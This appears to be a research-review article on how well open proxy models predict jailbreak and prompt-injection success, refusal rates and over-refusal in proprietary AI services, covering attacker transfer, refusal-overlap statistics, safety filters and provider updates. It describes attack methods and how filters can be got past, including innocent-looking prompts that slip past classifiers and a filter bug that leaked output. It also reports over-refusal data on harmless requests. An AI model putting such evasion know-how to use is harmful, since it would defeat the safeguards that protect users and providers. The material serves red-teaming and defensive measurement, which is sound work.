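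False alarms are also easier for a tester to discover than false assurance. If prompts that worked on the proxy all fail on the target, the tester will find out within a few dozen queries. To discover false assurance, the tester would have to try prompts on the target that failed on the proxy or were never tried on it, and a tester who uses the proxy to choose prompts won't send those.

### Defences tuned to a proxy

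A developer can make the same mistakes when building a defence. A company might collect 500 prompts that jailbreak an open model and adjust its own product until it blocks 495 of them. The company would learn little about the product's weaknesses from the 99% block rate, because some of the 500 prompts may never have worked on the product, and the collection leaves out prompts that work on the product but not on the open model.

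Image classifiers provide an extreme example. Developers often harden a classifier by attacking it during training and teaching it to give the right label anyway, and some save time by using a quick, simple attack. Lin describes how the network may then suddenly learn "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which defeat the quick attack almost perfectly without making the network truly robust. Its accuracy against a more thorough attack can drop to nearly zero within a few rounds of training. A developer who checked only with the quick attack would think training was going very well. The parallel with chat models is loose, because image classifiers are much simpler, but the measurement error is the same.

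*Climbing the Hill* tests attacks on a language model whose developers trained it specifically to withstand prompt injections, including ones that adapt to it. A standard, fixed injection succeeded in 3.6% of cases, and an untrained attacker model succeeded in none. An attacker trained on GPT-5.6-Terra, and never on the defended model, succeeded in 49% of cases on the first try and 87% within ten tries.

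### Transfer of strings, phrasings and policies

Much of the apparent conflict between that last result and everything above comes from a difference in what was transferred. The last result involved an attacker that was trained on one model and did very well on another, whereas the 13-model study tested strings, most of which didn't transfer.

A string is an exact sequence of characters. If it works because of how one model processes those characters, there's little reason to expect it to work on another. A phrasing, such as a persona or a fictional setting, works through its meaning, which any capable model understands in roughly the same way, so it is more likely to work on other models. In Angell and colleagues' fixed set of prompts, personas transferred far more often than ciphers. But readability isn't enough, as the fluent prompts that failed on Llama 2 show. A policy is a learned way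 of writing prompts. It can write a new prompt for every request and every attempt, so it may succeed on two models even if no single prompt works on both.

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), researchers at Capital One trained policies that learn which combinations of harmful request and disguise to try. They trained each policy on one open model, either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-70B, and then ran it unchanged on the other for 5,000 attempts. They tested a cautious version, which kept trying a wide variety of combinations, and an aggressive version, which concentrated on combinations that had worked. The baseline combined requests and disguises at random.

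| | ASR on Mistral-7B | ASR on Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| **Random combinations** | 25.2% | 8.8% |
| **Cautious policy, trained on the same model** | 36.3% | 15.5% |
| **Cautious policy, trained on the other model** | 31.2% | 18.4% |
| **Aggressive policy, trained on the same model** | 56.7% | 45.0% |
| **Aggressive policy, trained on the other model** | 55.5% | 25.4% |

The transferred policies beat the baseline in all four cases and reached between 56% and 119% of the rate achieved by a policy trained on the target model. The comparison somewhat favors the transferred policies, because they had finished learning before they were tested. The same-model rates cover all 10,000 attempts of the training run, including early ones when the policy was still learning. This may explain why one transferred policy did better on a new model than a policy trained on that model.

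The policies also chose which harmful requests to make. As the aggressive version learned, it narrowed its choice of requests but hardly changed its range of disguises. The researchers infer that the models guard against particular kinds of request more than particular kinds of disguise. Much of what transferred may therefore have been knowledge of which requests models tend to answer. That would be less useful to a tester who has a fixed list of requests and wants to know how often jailbreaks succeed on it.

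Even when the advantage transferred, the attack success rate (ASR) changed between models. The aggressive policy trained on Mistral-7B had an ASR of 57% on that model and 25% on Llama-3-70B, so Mistral's figure would have overstated Llama's by a factor of more than two. The policy trained on Llama had an ASR of 45% on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

The attacker trained on GPT-5.6-Terra had similar results across more models. *Climbing the Hill* reports its success rates on six models that it had never trained on, again for prompt injection. Within ten tries, these ranged from 22% on Gemini-3.6-flash to 95% on DeepSeek-v4-flash, while an untrained version of the same attacker never exceeded 0.2%. The ability to attack clearly transferred to models from several companies. But the attacker's rate on Terra was 45%, which would have underestimated its rate on the other six models by up to 50 points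 and overestimated it by up to 23. The closest match was 47% on GPT-6-Luna, which is also an OpenAI model. Even there, the rate differed widely between tasks, at 80% for those involving the code-sharing site GitHub and 15% for shopping.

The source in that experiment was a strong commercial model rather than a small open one, which probably helped. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which trained attackers to jailbreak models over several turns of conversation, found that attackers transferred less well when trained on a model with weaker safety, and better when trained on stronger models or a mixture. Even so, an attacker trained on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, did well on Qwen2.5-7B and less well on Llama 3.1 8B. A weaker source can still help. In the Capital One experiment, training on the easier Mistral nearly tripled the baseline rate against the harder Llama. The benefit may depend on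 how far apart the two models are.

Successive versions of one model are a more promising pair. *Climbing the Hill* trained its attacker further on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and the attacker then succeeded within ten tries in 82% of cases on that version. Without more training, it succeeded in 74% of cases on version 1.3, although Meta had reported that the new version was better at resisting prompt injections. An estimate based on the old version would have been only 8 points too high. But in *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones, so an estimate based on a model's own predecessor can still overstate its ASR by a factor of almost two.

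## How far open and proprietary models refuse the same requests

A tester can also compare two models without any jailbreaks, by sending both the same undisguised requests and recording which ones each model refuses. If the target answers a request that the proxy refuses, that request needs no jailbreak on the target. But agreement on undisguised requests is weak evidence that the models will agree on disguised ones, as Meade and colleagues found with their imitation of Llama-2-7B-chat.

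### Seven models and 1,100 alarming but harmless requests

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of over-refusal (also called false refusal), measured this kind of agreement on requests that sound dangerous but aren't. One language model wrote requests meant to sound as alarming as possible while staying harmless, and a second assessed whether each was really unsafe. The researchers kept only the requests that at least one of four open models refused, then worked with human annotators to select about 1,100 of them, on 44 topics, as a test set.

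For the overlap analysis they compared three proprietary models (GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and four open ones (Llama-3.3-70B, Phi-4, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3). Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged which responses were refusals. For each pair of models, they calculated

overlap of A with B = requests that both refused / requests that A refused

Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 67% of the requests that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused 77% of those that Claude refused. Other models also refused more than 80% of the requests that Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3 refused.

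The matrix includes no 8-billion-parameter Llama, so it can't show how well Llama-3-8B-Instruct matches a closed model. Zhang and colleagues plot the overlaps for Llama-3.3-70B but don't discuss them. Llama-3.3-70B refused 31.5% of the test requests, and GPT-4.5 refused more than half. Even if GPT-4.5 also refused every request that Llama-3.3-70B refused, those requests would make up at most 63% of GPT-4.5's refusals. Two of the four models that screened the requests were also Llamas, and none was proprietary, so the test set probably contains more requests that Llamas refuse than a neutral selection would.

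Every refusal in this analysis is a mistake of too much caution, whereas a successful jailbreak is a mistake of too little. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the two are only loosely connected. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on general examples, with and without 1,300 examples of good answers to FalseReject requests. Adding those examples raised the share of test requests that got a full or safely limited answer from 66% to 99%, but lowered the success rates of four jailbreak methods by only 2.5 to 6 percentage points. A proxy could therefore match a target's jailbreak rate quite closely and still wrongly refuse requests far more or far less often.

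### What an overlap of 67% means

The two overlaps for GPT-4.5 and Claude have the same numerator, the number of requests that both refused. They differ only because the models refused different numbers of requests in total. Their ratio is 0.77 / 0.67 = 1.15, so GPT-4.5 refused about 15% more requests than Claude did.

GPT-4.5 and Claude probably refuse somewhat different kinds of requests, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. GPT-4.5 was the stricter model overall, yet it refused only 77% of the requests that Claude refused. If both models had ranked the requests from least to most alarming in the same order, and GPT-4.5 had differed only in having a slightly lower threshold for refusing, it would have refused all of them. Some of the gap may be the judge's error, since its labels matched those of a human majority on 92.5% of the responses in a separate check.

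Even unrelated models refuse some of the same requests by chance. If GPT-4.5 refused 55% of the requests, Claude must have refused about 48%. If their refusals were unrelated, Claude would have refused 48% of the requests GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 would have refused 55% of those Claude refused. The real overlaps are both 1.4 times as high. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.42. That is a moderate relationship, and it looks much less impressive than the 77% overlap.

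Chance inflates the overlap much more on harmful requests, because nearly every model refuses nearly all of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 jailbreak prompts, if every failed prompt counts as a refusal, the proxy refuses 700 prompts and the target refuses 680 of those, an overlap of 97%. But the target refuses 88% of all the prompts, so knowing that the proxy refused one raises the chance that the target did too by only nine points. The proxy's attack success rate of 30% is also a poor estimate of the target's, which is 12%. The overlap can be high despite this error because it leaves out the 300 prompts that the proxy didn't refuse.

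Reports of overlap should include each model's refusal rate. The overlap of model A with model B can't exceed B's refusal rate divided by A's, and without the rates a reader can't tell whether a high overlap reflects a real similarity or just two models that refuse almost everything.

### Harmful, controversial and harmless requests

Refusal rates for more recent models come from Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. In August 2026, before the main experiment on persuasion, Jordan sent 7,664 requests from ten public test sets to six proprietary models, once each and with no earlier conversation. A response counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it as one. Pooling the results by type of request gives these refusal rates:

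| | Harmful (601 requests) | Controversial (1,149) | Harmless (5,914) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 73% | 3% | 5% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 98% | 20% | 20% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 77% | 4% | 9% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 96% | 10% | 15% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 95% | 8% | 11% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 89% | 6% | 6% |

The rates cover only refusals that the models wrote themselves. Anthropic's filter stopped more than a fifth of the harmful requests to Opus 5, and counting those as refusals would raise the model's first figure from 73% to 95%. The other responses were not all harmful answers, because some were partial answers and the judges disagreed about others.

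Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini each refused so many of the harmful requests that their refusals must overlap on at least 93% of the set, so a high overlap would not be evidence of similar judgement. On the harmless requests, the refusal rates allow a much wider range of overlap. Haiku might have refused every request that Opus 5 refused, or none of them. Even if it refused them all, Opus 5 would have refused only 27% of the requests that Haiku refused.

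Models from the same developer were not always equally strict. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 refused harmless requests nearly four times as often as its Opus 5, while Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had almost the same rate. However, *RefusalBench*, a comparison of 18 frontier models on biology requests, found that the provider predicted refusals. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service, which the paper attributes to how users access the models, not to the models' weights.

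A single refusal rate for all types of request would hide most of these differences. In Jordan's collection, 77% of the requests are harmless, so an overall rate largely measures over-refusal. *RefusalBench* found that Grok 4.20 was the best of 18 models at separating requests it should refuse from those it should answer, though it ranked seventh in overall refusal rate.

The choice of test set matters even among harmless requests. Each of Jordan's six models refused at most 3% of XSTest, an older set of harmless questions that sound unsafe, so high agreement between models on this set would mean little. The same six models refused between 15% and 45% of the FalseReject requests.

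The same model can refuse a request once and not the next time. Jordan took the harmless and controversial requests that each model had refused and sent them to it four more times. Depending on the model, between 2% and 15% of the requests with enough clear verdicts got a mixture of refusals and other responses. A looser rule for cases where the judges disagreed raised this to between 22% and 35%. The refusals of two models that are equally likely to refuse each request could therefore fall well short of complete overlap when each request is sent only once.

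How a model words its refusals can also distort the comparison. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o both tend to refuse with one fixed sentence when they give no reason, while newer models vary their wording and explain themselves more. A list of refusal phrases should therefore work well on Llama. On Jordan's newer targets, such a list overestimated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate, at 33% compared with the judges' 21%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. The list underestimated Opus 5's rate, at 7% compared with the judges' 12%. A tester who checked the list only on an open Llama would miss both errors.

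### An 8B Llama beside closed models

None of Jordan's models is open. Zhang and colleagues report refusal rates for the open Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the successor of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and two closed Claude models on five sets of requests that look unsafe but are meant to be safe to answer.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OR-Bench** | 3.5% | 8.5% | 23.1% |
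| **XSTest** | 8.8% | 13.2% | 17.6% |
| **PHTest** | 11.6% | 25.6% | 39.8% |
| **OKTest** | 21.0% | 27.0% | 38.3% |
| **FalseReject** | 48.1% | 58.1% | 84.3% |

Llama's refusal rates rank the five sets in the same order as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but they are lower on every set. Sonnet's rates are 1.2 to 2.4 times Llama's, and Haiku's are 1.8 to 6.6 times Llama's, so no single multiplier would convert Llama's rates into either model's.

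An open model's refusal rate can also start or stop matching a closed model's when the closed model changes. On FalseReject, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate was 36 points below Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 45% of these requests in Jordan's test, so the old Llama figure now looks like a good estimate. But that figure is almost twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 26%. The two studies used different judges, so a gap of a few points between their results means little.

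Two studies can report considerably different results for the same 8B Llama. *aiXamine* (2025), an automated test suite for language models, scored Llama-3.1-8B at 97 out of 100 for answering OKTest's harmless requests, whereas Zhang and colleagues' refusal rate implies a score of about 79. On OR-Bench, *aiXamine* gave the lower score, 74, compared with about 96 based on Zhang and colleagues' refusal rate. Different judges, settings or selections of requests could explain these gaps, so a tester shouldn't take the proxy's rate from one study and the target's from another.

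The two Claude models in the table aren't matched with Llama on harmful requests. But an experiment with the pretrained Llama-3-8B shows that comparing models only on plainly harmful requests can miss a large difference in how they handle harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues trained it, as they had Qwen, both with and without the FalseReject examples. On four sets of harmful requests, the two resulting models refused or gave a safely limited answer at rates within about one percentage point of each other. On the harmless FalseReject requests, one gave a usable answer 57% of the time and the other 99%.

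To find out whether models refuse the same requests, a tester needs each model's response to each request, not just its refusal rate. Some of this data is public. AIMS's *XSTest*, from a group at Stanford, has responses from 81 models to 450 harmless and unsafe requests, and AIMS's *OR-Bench* has responses from 26 models to 150 sensitive but safe requests and 150 toxic ones. Anyone can calculate overlaps from these, but AIMS marks XSTest as saturated, meaning that current models get nearly all of it right. If a model refused 2% of 250 harmless questions, its overlap with another model would depend on only five refusals.

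Models that refuse the same request may give different reasons. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on tasks for AI agents. Under one test condition, Llama refused 95% of the harmful tasks and gpt-oss refused nearly all of them. But gpt-oss gave harm as its only reason in 99% of cases, while Llama did so in 27% and gave no reason in 65%. The stated reason isn't necessarily what caused the refusal, so finding the cause takes a different kind of experiment.

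### Agreement on answers and agreement on causes

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) changed the input to eleven models and measured how their answers changed. The models were four Llamas (including Llama-3.1-8B), four Qwen2.5 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The main test, BoolQ, has 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage to answer from.

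For each question they took the probabilities that a model gave to the two answers and calculated its log-odds:

log-odds = log(probability of yes) − log(probability of no)

A model that gives yes a 90% probability and no 10% has log-odds of 2.2. The researchers then deleted one sentence at a time. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of yes to 60%, the log-odds fall to 0.4, and the difference of 1.8 is that sentence's attribution, the effect it had on the answer. They compared these quantities between models using r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's values explains.

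| Level of fidelity | What it compares | Median r² on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | Both models' log-odds | 0.72 |
| **Attribution** | The effect of each deletion on both models' log-odds | 0.45 |
| **Mechanistic** | Internal measurements, such as average attention (how much weight a model gives each part of the text) | 0.90 for average attention |
| **Cross-level** | The proxy's internal measurements and the target's attributions | 0.002 for average attention |

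The first two levels require only the probabilities of a few likely words, which some closed services provide. For pairs of one open and one closed model, median fidelity was 0.67 for prediction and 0.40 for attribution. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, median attribution fidelity over all pairs fell to 0.17. Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of the 385 comparisons.

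The open models attended to much the same parts of a passage, but their attention gave almost no indication of which sentences changed another model's answer. This cross-level result is a reason for caution about explaining a closed model by looking inside an open one.

Part of the gap between prediction and attribution arises because most questions have a clear correct answer, and competent models tend to find it, which pushes their log-odds in the same direction. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o had a prediction fidelity of 0.66 over all the questions. When the questions were split by whether the correct answer was yes or no, it was only 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. Within each group, the gap between prediction and attribution was small or absent. Across all model pairs, the median prediction and attribution fidelities were 0.50 and 0.43 on the yes questions, and 0.41 and 0.43 on the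 no questions.

According to the abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* on the ICML website, prediction fidelity "substantially overstates" agreement on what drives the answers. In the later full text, the gap between the two remains for the pooled data but narrows, and can even reverse, when the correct answer is held fixed. This more qualified wording fits the numbers better.

A proxy can also do much better in some cases than its average suggests. Chlenski and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced each of six closed models. In the third of cases where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, the proxy was right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 42% to 48% in the rest. Selecting the questions on which the proxy was most confident didn't help. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2026) reports over 90% fidelity for explanations from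 cheap proxy models, at 9.5% of the cost of using the expensive model. Its method first checks statistically that the two models agree locally, so the result supports using a proxy only after checking it against the target.

### From yes-or-no questions to refusals

Whether a request is harmful affects agreement on refusals much as the correct answer affects agreement on BoolQ. Suppose a proxy and a target each receive 400 plainly harmful requests, which both refuse, and 500 plainly harmless ones, which both answer. They also receive 100 borderline requests, and each refuses its own random half. The models agree on 950 of the 1,000 requests, and kappa is 0.90. On the borderline requests alone, kappa is zero. A tester who pooled all three types would report excellent agreement, even though the proxy can't predict which borderline requests the target will refuse, and those are the only ones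 on which the target's behaviour is in doubt.

Of the four levels, attribution fidelity is the closest to what a jailbreak tester wants to know. A jailbreak changes the wording of a request, and the tester hopes the change will affect the target as it affected the proxy. The BoolQ results suggest that two models could agree on plain requests and still react differently to jailbroken versions of them. But deleting a sentence from a passage is a much milder change than wrapping a request in a role-play. Chlenski and colleagues also tested neither refusals nor jailbreaks, so their median of 0.45 does not estimate how well jailbreak effects transfer from proxy to target.

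A proxy can have a perfect r² or AUROC against the target and still give the wrong refusal rate. If the target's log-odds of refusing were always 3 higher than the proxy's, r² would be 1, but the target would refuse 95% of the time on requests that the proxy refused half the time.

Log-odds are also harder to get for a refusal than for a yes or a no, because a refusal can take many forms and a response's first words may mislead, as GPT-5 mini's often do. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 models because they gave users no word probabilities. A tester could instead send each request many times and count the refusals, but a few tries would miss small differences, just as ten responses per prompt were too few to reveal rare failures in the comparison of twenty open models.

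## Filters, response policies and updates in proprietary services

A closed target is normally a service built around a model, so its users can have a very different level of protection from users of an open model that refuses nearly the same requests. The provider usually adds a system prompt. An input filter may stop a request before the model answers, and an output filter may cut off the answer while the model is writing it. The provider also has account rules and monitors use so that it can warn or ban people afterwards. A downloaded copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct has none of these layers, so at best it approximates the model inside the service.

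Filters can account for a large share of the refusals an outsider sees. When Jordan sent 7,664 test requests to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's filter stopped 794 of them and the model itself refused 790, so just over half of the refusals came from the filter. On OR-Bench's harder set of harmless requests, the filter's share was 74%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no input blocks. Jordan could distinguish filter blocks from model refusals because the services return codes that give the reason for a stop. The requests were ordinary benchmark questions, so the shares may differ for jailbreaks.

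### How a filter changes the success rate

In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, 120 worked on the target, an ASR of 12%. Suppose that was the model alone, and the provider's filters stop 90% of those 120. Then

service ASR = model ASR × (1 − share of successful prompts stopped) = 12% × 0.10 = 1.2%

The proxy's ASR was 30%, which was 2.5 times too high for the model and is 25 times too high for the service.

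Estimating a service's attack success rate (ASR) from its model's unfiltered ASR requires the share of successful prompts that the filters block. Suppose 120 of 1,000 prompts would succeed without filters. If the provider reports only that its filters blocked 900 of the 1,000, the service's ASR could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, because the filters may have blocked all 120 successful prompts, or only 20 of them along with the 880 that the model would have refused anyway. Filters that block only 108 prompts stop 90% of the jailbreaks if all 108 would have succeeded. Measuring the share of successful prompts blocked requires the model's unfiltered responses, which usually only the provider has.

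The share that the filters stop also depends on the mix of prompts. If 100 of the 120 successful prompts are openly about something dangerous and 20 look innocent, and the filters stop 98 of the first group and 10 of the second, they stop 90% overall but only 50% of the innocent-looking prompts. On a new collection of only innocent-looking prompts, a model ASR of 12% would become a service ASR of 6%, five times the first estimate of 1.2%. Someone trying to get past the filters would look for these prompts. Nothing makes a search on a bare proxy favour them, and it may produce text that filters catch easily. Meade and colleagues note that several proposed defences filter inputs because many automated attacks look unnatural.

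Most of the published filter results concern a few subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons. For example, a model might have an attack success rate (ASR) of 12% on every subject in a set of 1,000 prompts, 200 of them about weapons. Filters that stop 90% of the successful weapons prompts but nothing else would lower the service's ASR to 9.8%. A tester who applied the 90% to the whole set would report 1.2%.

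Account rules limit the number of attempts without changing the ASR per prompt. At an ASR of 1.2%, someone who loses their account after 20 independent attempts has about a 21% chance of succeeding at least once before that. With 200 attempts, the chance would be 91%.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published measurements of its own filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to check inputs and another to check outputs. They started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had language models generate examples of each. They then translated, reworded and disguised the examples for variety. The output filter scores a response as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

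In automated tests on chemical weapons, the model alone refused 14% of jailbreak attempts that the researchers had kept out of the training data. With the filters, the system refused over 95%. An attempt that isn't refused may still produce nothing useful, so the ASR was at most 86% without the filters and 5% with them. If the model refused the same 14% in both tests, the filters stopped at least 94% of the attempts that got past it (81 of every 86). The filters also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

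The study's best-known result comes from an earlier, stricter prototype. People competing for prizes spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, and nobody found a single method that got it to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused many more harmless requests than the later version, and the 0.38-point rise in refusals applies only to that later version.

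*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared the original design with three later ones. People again tried to break each system, this time with eight target questions. The paper counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five of the questions answered with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answers.

| | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
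|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate input and output filters** | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| **One filter that reads the prompt and response together** | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| **A cheap filter first, a stronger one if it raises an alarm** | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| **Production system** | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production system starts with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores to determine whether to block.

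The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in robustness over the original design is less certain because the counts are so small. At the original design's rate, testers would have expected 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The rates also aren't ASRs, because the queries include all the failed tries that went into developing an attack, so one in 198,000 can't be compared with a proxy's 30%.

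A separate test produced a figure closer to an ASR. The researchers applied the filters to about 7,000 fixed jailbreak exchanges on weapons, using a grader that excluded refusals, and the best version of the probe had an ASR of about 1.4% on its own. They counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point, which they acknowledge may understate the ASR because a user might already have read something harmful by then.

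Combining the probe with a small external classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two external classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the external classifier's, so the two probably missed different attacks. Multiplying filters' miss rates assumes that their errors are independent. Two filters that each miss 10% of successful jailbreaks will together miss 1% under that assumption, but 10% if they miss the same ones.

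A tester can put an open filter such as Llama Guard around Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but this doesn't reproduce the closed service's own filter. Anthropic's probe, for example, works only on the activations of the Claude model it was trained for. The filter may also matter more than the model. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues' filters guarded two different Claude models, but the researchers didn't think this affected the result much, because the 2025 study had found that the classifiers mainly determined the whole system's robustness. If that holds generally, even a perfect proxy for the model would be of little use for estimating the service's ASR on filtered subjects.

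### One model in two services

A single model can be two targets if it is deployed with different safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes them as two configurations with identical weights. Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Any proxy gives the same estimate for both because the underlying model is the same. However, some requests that Fable's filters would stop are permitted uses of Mythos, so a tester can't count successes on the two in the same way.

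On most interfaces, when Fable's classifiers flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The classifiers flagged requests throughout Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, so Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on those tests. A tester who compared Llama with Fable 5.1 on such tasks would mostly be comparing Llama with Opus 4.8.

With this kind of handover, the ASR must also count harmful responses from the model that receives the flagged prompts. Suppose the classifiers flag 90 of 100 jailbreak prompts, Opus 4.8 gives harmful help on 5 of those 90, and Fable does so on 4 of the other 10. The service's ASR is then 9%. If the service had blocked the 90 flagged prompts, its ASR would have been 4%.

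The system prompt can make a big difference too. Anthropic sent harmful requests in seven languages to several models through its programming interface with no system prompt, and again in the setting of its Claude.ai app, with the app's system prompt. Fable 5.1's production filters were off in both cases. These are the shares of responses that Anthropic did not grade as harmless:

| | No system prompt | Claude.ai system prompt |
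|---|---|---|
| **Fable 5.1** | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| **Opus 5** | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| **Sonnet 5** | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| **Fable 5** | 3.1% | 0.5% |

Fable 5.1 had the worst rate of the four without a system prompt and was practically tied for the best with one. A proxy that perfectly reproduced the models' behaviour without a system prompt would therefore have ranked them incorrectly for users of the app. Most of the requests were direct rather than elaborate jailbreaks. Anthropic graded the responses strictly, flagging some for procedural detail even though they discouraged the activity, so the absolute rates probably overstate the harm.

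### Partial answers instead of refusals

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was released when safety training mostly taught models to choose between answering and refusing. OpenAI has since described a different approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), safe-completion training, which is based on the safety of the output instead of the apparent intent of the request. For example, a question about how burglars open a certain lock could come from a burglar or a worried homeowner. A hard refusal would help neither, but a safe completion might explain that the lock is weak and recommend a better one, without giving instructions for opening it.

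The training has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reason about the text of the safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards the model for being helpful, either directly or by suggesting a safe alternative. OpenAI compared GPT-5, which had this training, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses), more helpful, and less harmful when it failed. GPT-5 was also a newer model, which may explain part of the difference, but the paper reports that controlled experiments also favoured the new training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of similar post-training work that adds explanations and safer alternatives to refusals.

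A target that gives partial answers is harder to compare with an older proxy. Suppose the proxy refuses 70 of 100 jailbreak prompts and gives harmful help on 30, while the target refuses 40, gives a safe partial answer to 50, and gives harmful help on 10. If a judge counts everything except a refusal as a success, the attack success rate is 30% for the proxy and 60% for the target, even though the target gives harmful help a third as often. The judge therefore has to assess the content of each response, not only whether it is a refusal.

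A response can also combine a refusal with problematic content. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. In one case it wouldn't name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. A judge that stopped at the refusal would miss such cases, and a yes-or-no judge would have to count each as a full success or a complete failure. Since safe-completion training is meant to reduce severity, a tester should report both how many successes there were and how harmful they were.

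The proxy and the target may also be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct starts its answer immediately, and Jordan cites earlier research suggesting that safety behaviour is concentrated in the first few tokens of a response. A jailbreak that changes how the response begins may work less well on a model that reasons about the policy first. But such a model may be more easily persuaded by a false justification. Anthropic's reviewers thought that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate, such as a historical exercise. Both models reason before they answer, so this doesn't show that reasoning caused the weakness. No study discussed here tests whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct predicts jailbreaks less well for models that reason about policy.

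### Updates and patches

Providers update their services, while a downloaded proxy stays the same. If a provider trains its model on the prompts in a public jailbreak collection, the target's ASR on that collection might fall from 12% to 6% while the proxy's stays at 30%. The proxy would then overestimate the target's ASR by a factor of 5 instead of 2.5, even though new jailbreaks might work on the target as well as before.

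Such a change is hard to detect in a small test. With a fresh sample of 100 prompts each time, the difference between measured ASRs of 12% and 6% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a six-point fall could easily be due to chance. Reusing the same prompts makes the comparison more sensitive, but if those prompts are public, they are also the ones the provider is most likely to have patched.

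Providers can change the filters without changing the model. Sharma and colleagues list this as an advantage of their method, since providers can use a new constitution to train new filters when a new threat appears. The rules can also loosen. Fable 5's safeguards tended to block searches for vulnerabilities in source code, but Fable 5.1 allows them for all users. A tester who counted such help as a jailbreak in both June and September would record a rise in ASR caused by the change of policy.

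Some providers offer pinned versions, which are fixed copies of a model with their own names. Of the nine models in Jordan's study, only GPT-5 mini was pinned. Jordan therefore treats the results for the other eight as descriptions of the services in August 2026, and warns that anyone who repeats the tests will be measuring whatever is running when they repeat them. Even when a model is pinned, the provider may still change the system prompt and filters around it.

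Meade and colleagues were cautious about their GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results because of unannounced patches, unknown filters and unknown system prompts. These cast more doubt on failures than on successes. A prompt tuned on an open model that works on GPT-4 has got past every safeguard in place that day. If it fails, the model may have resisted it, a filter may have caught it, or the provider may have recently trained the model against it. A low transfer rate to a closed service is therefore poor evidence that the proxy's ASR is wrong for the underlying model, but good evidence that it is wrong for the service.

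### The case for measuring the model alone

One argument for proxy testing is that the model's own resistance matters because filters sometimes fail. During the prize competition to break Anthropic's prototype, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens of output after the filter had flagged it. If a model has an ASR of 12% without a filter, a filter that stops 90% of successful jailbreaks lowers it to 1.2%. If that filter fails 1% of the time, the service's average ASR rises only to about 1.3%, which hides the 12% ASR during the failures.

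This is a good reason to measure the model separately, but a weaker reason to do so with a proxy, whose 30% would still be 2.5 times too high for a model at 12%. A proxy can also underestimate the rate. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the unfiltered model refused only 14% of the jailbreak attempts on chemical weapons. A proxy that resisted most of those attempts would have understated the risk if the filters failed.

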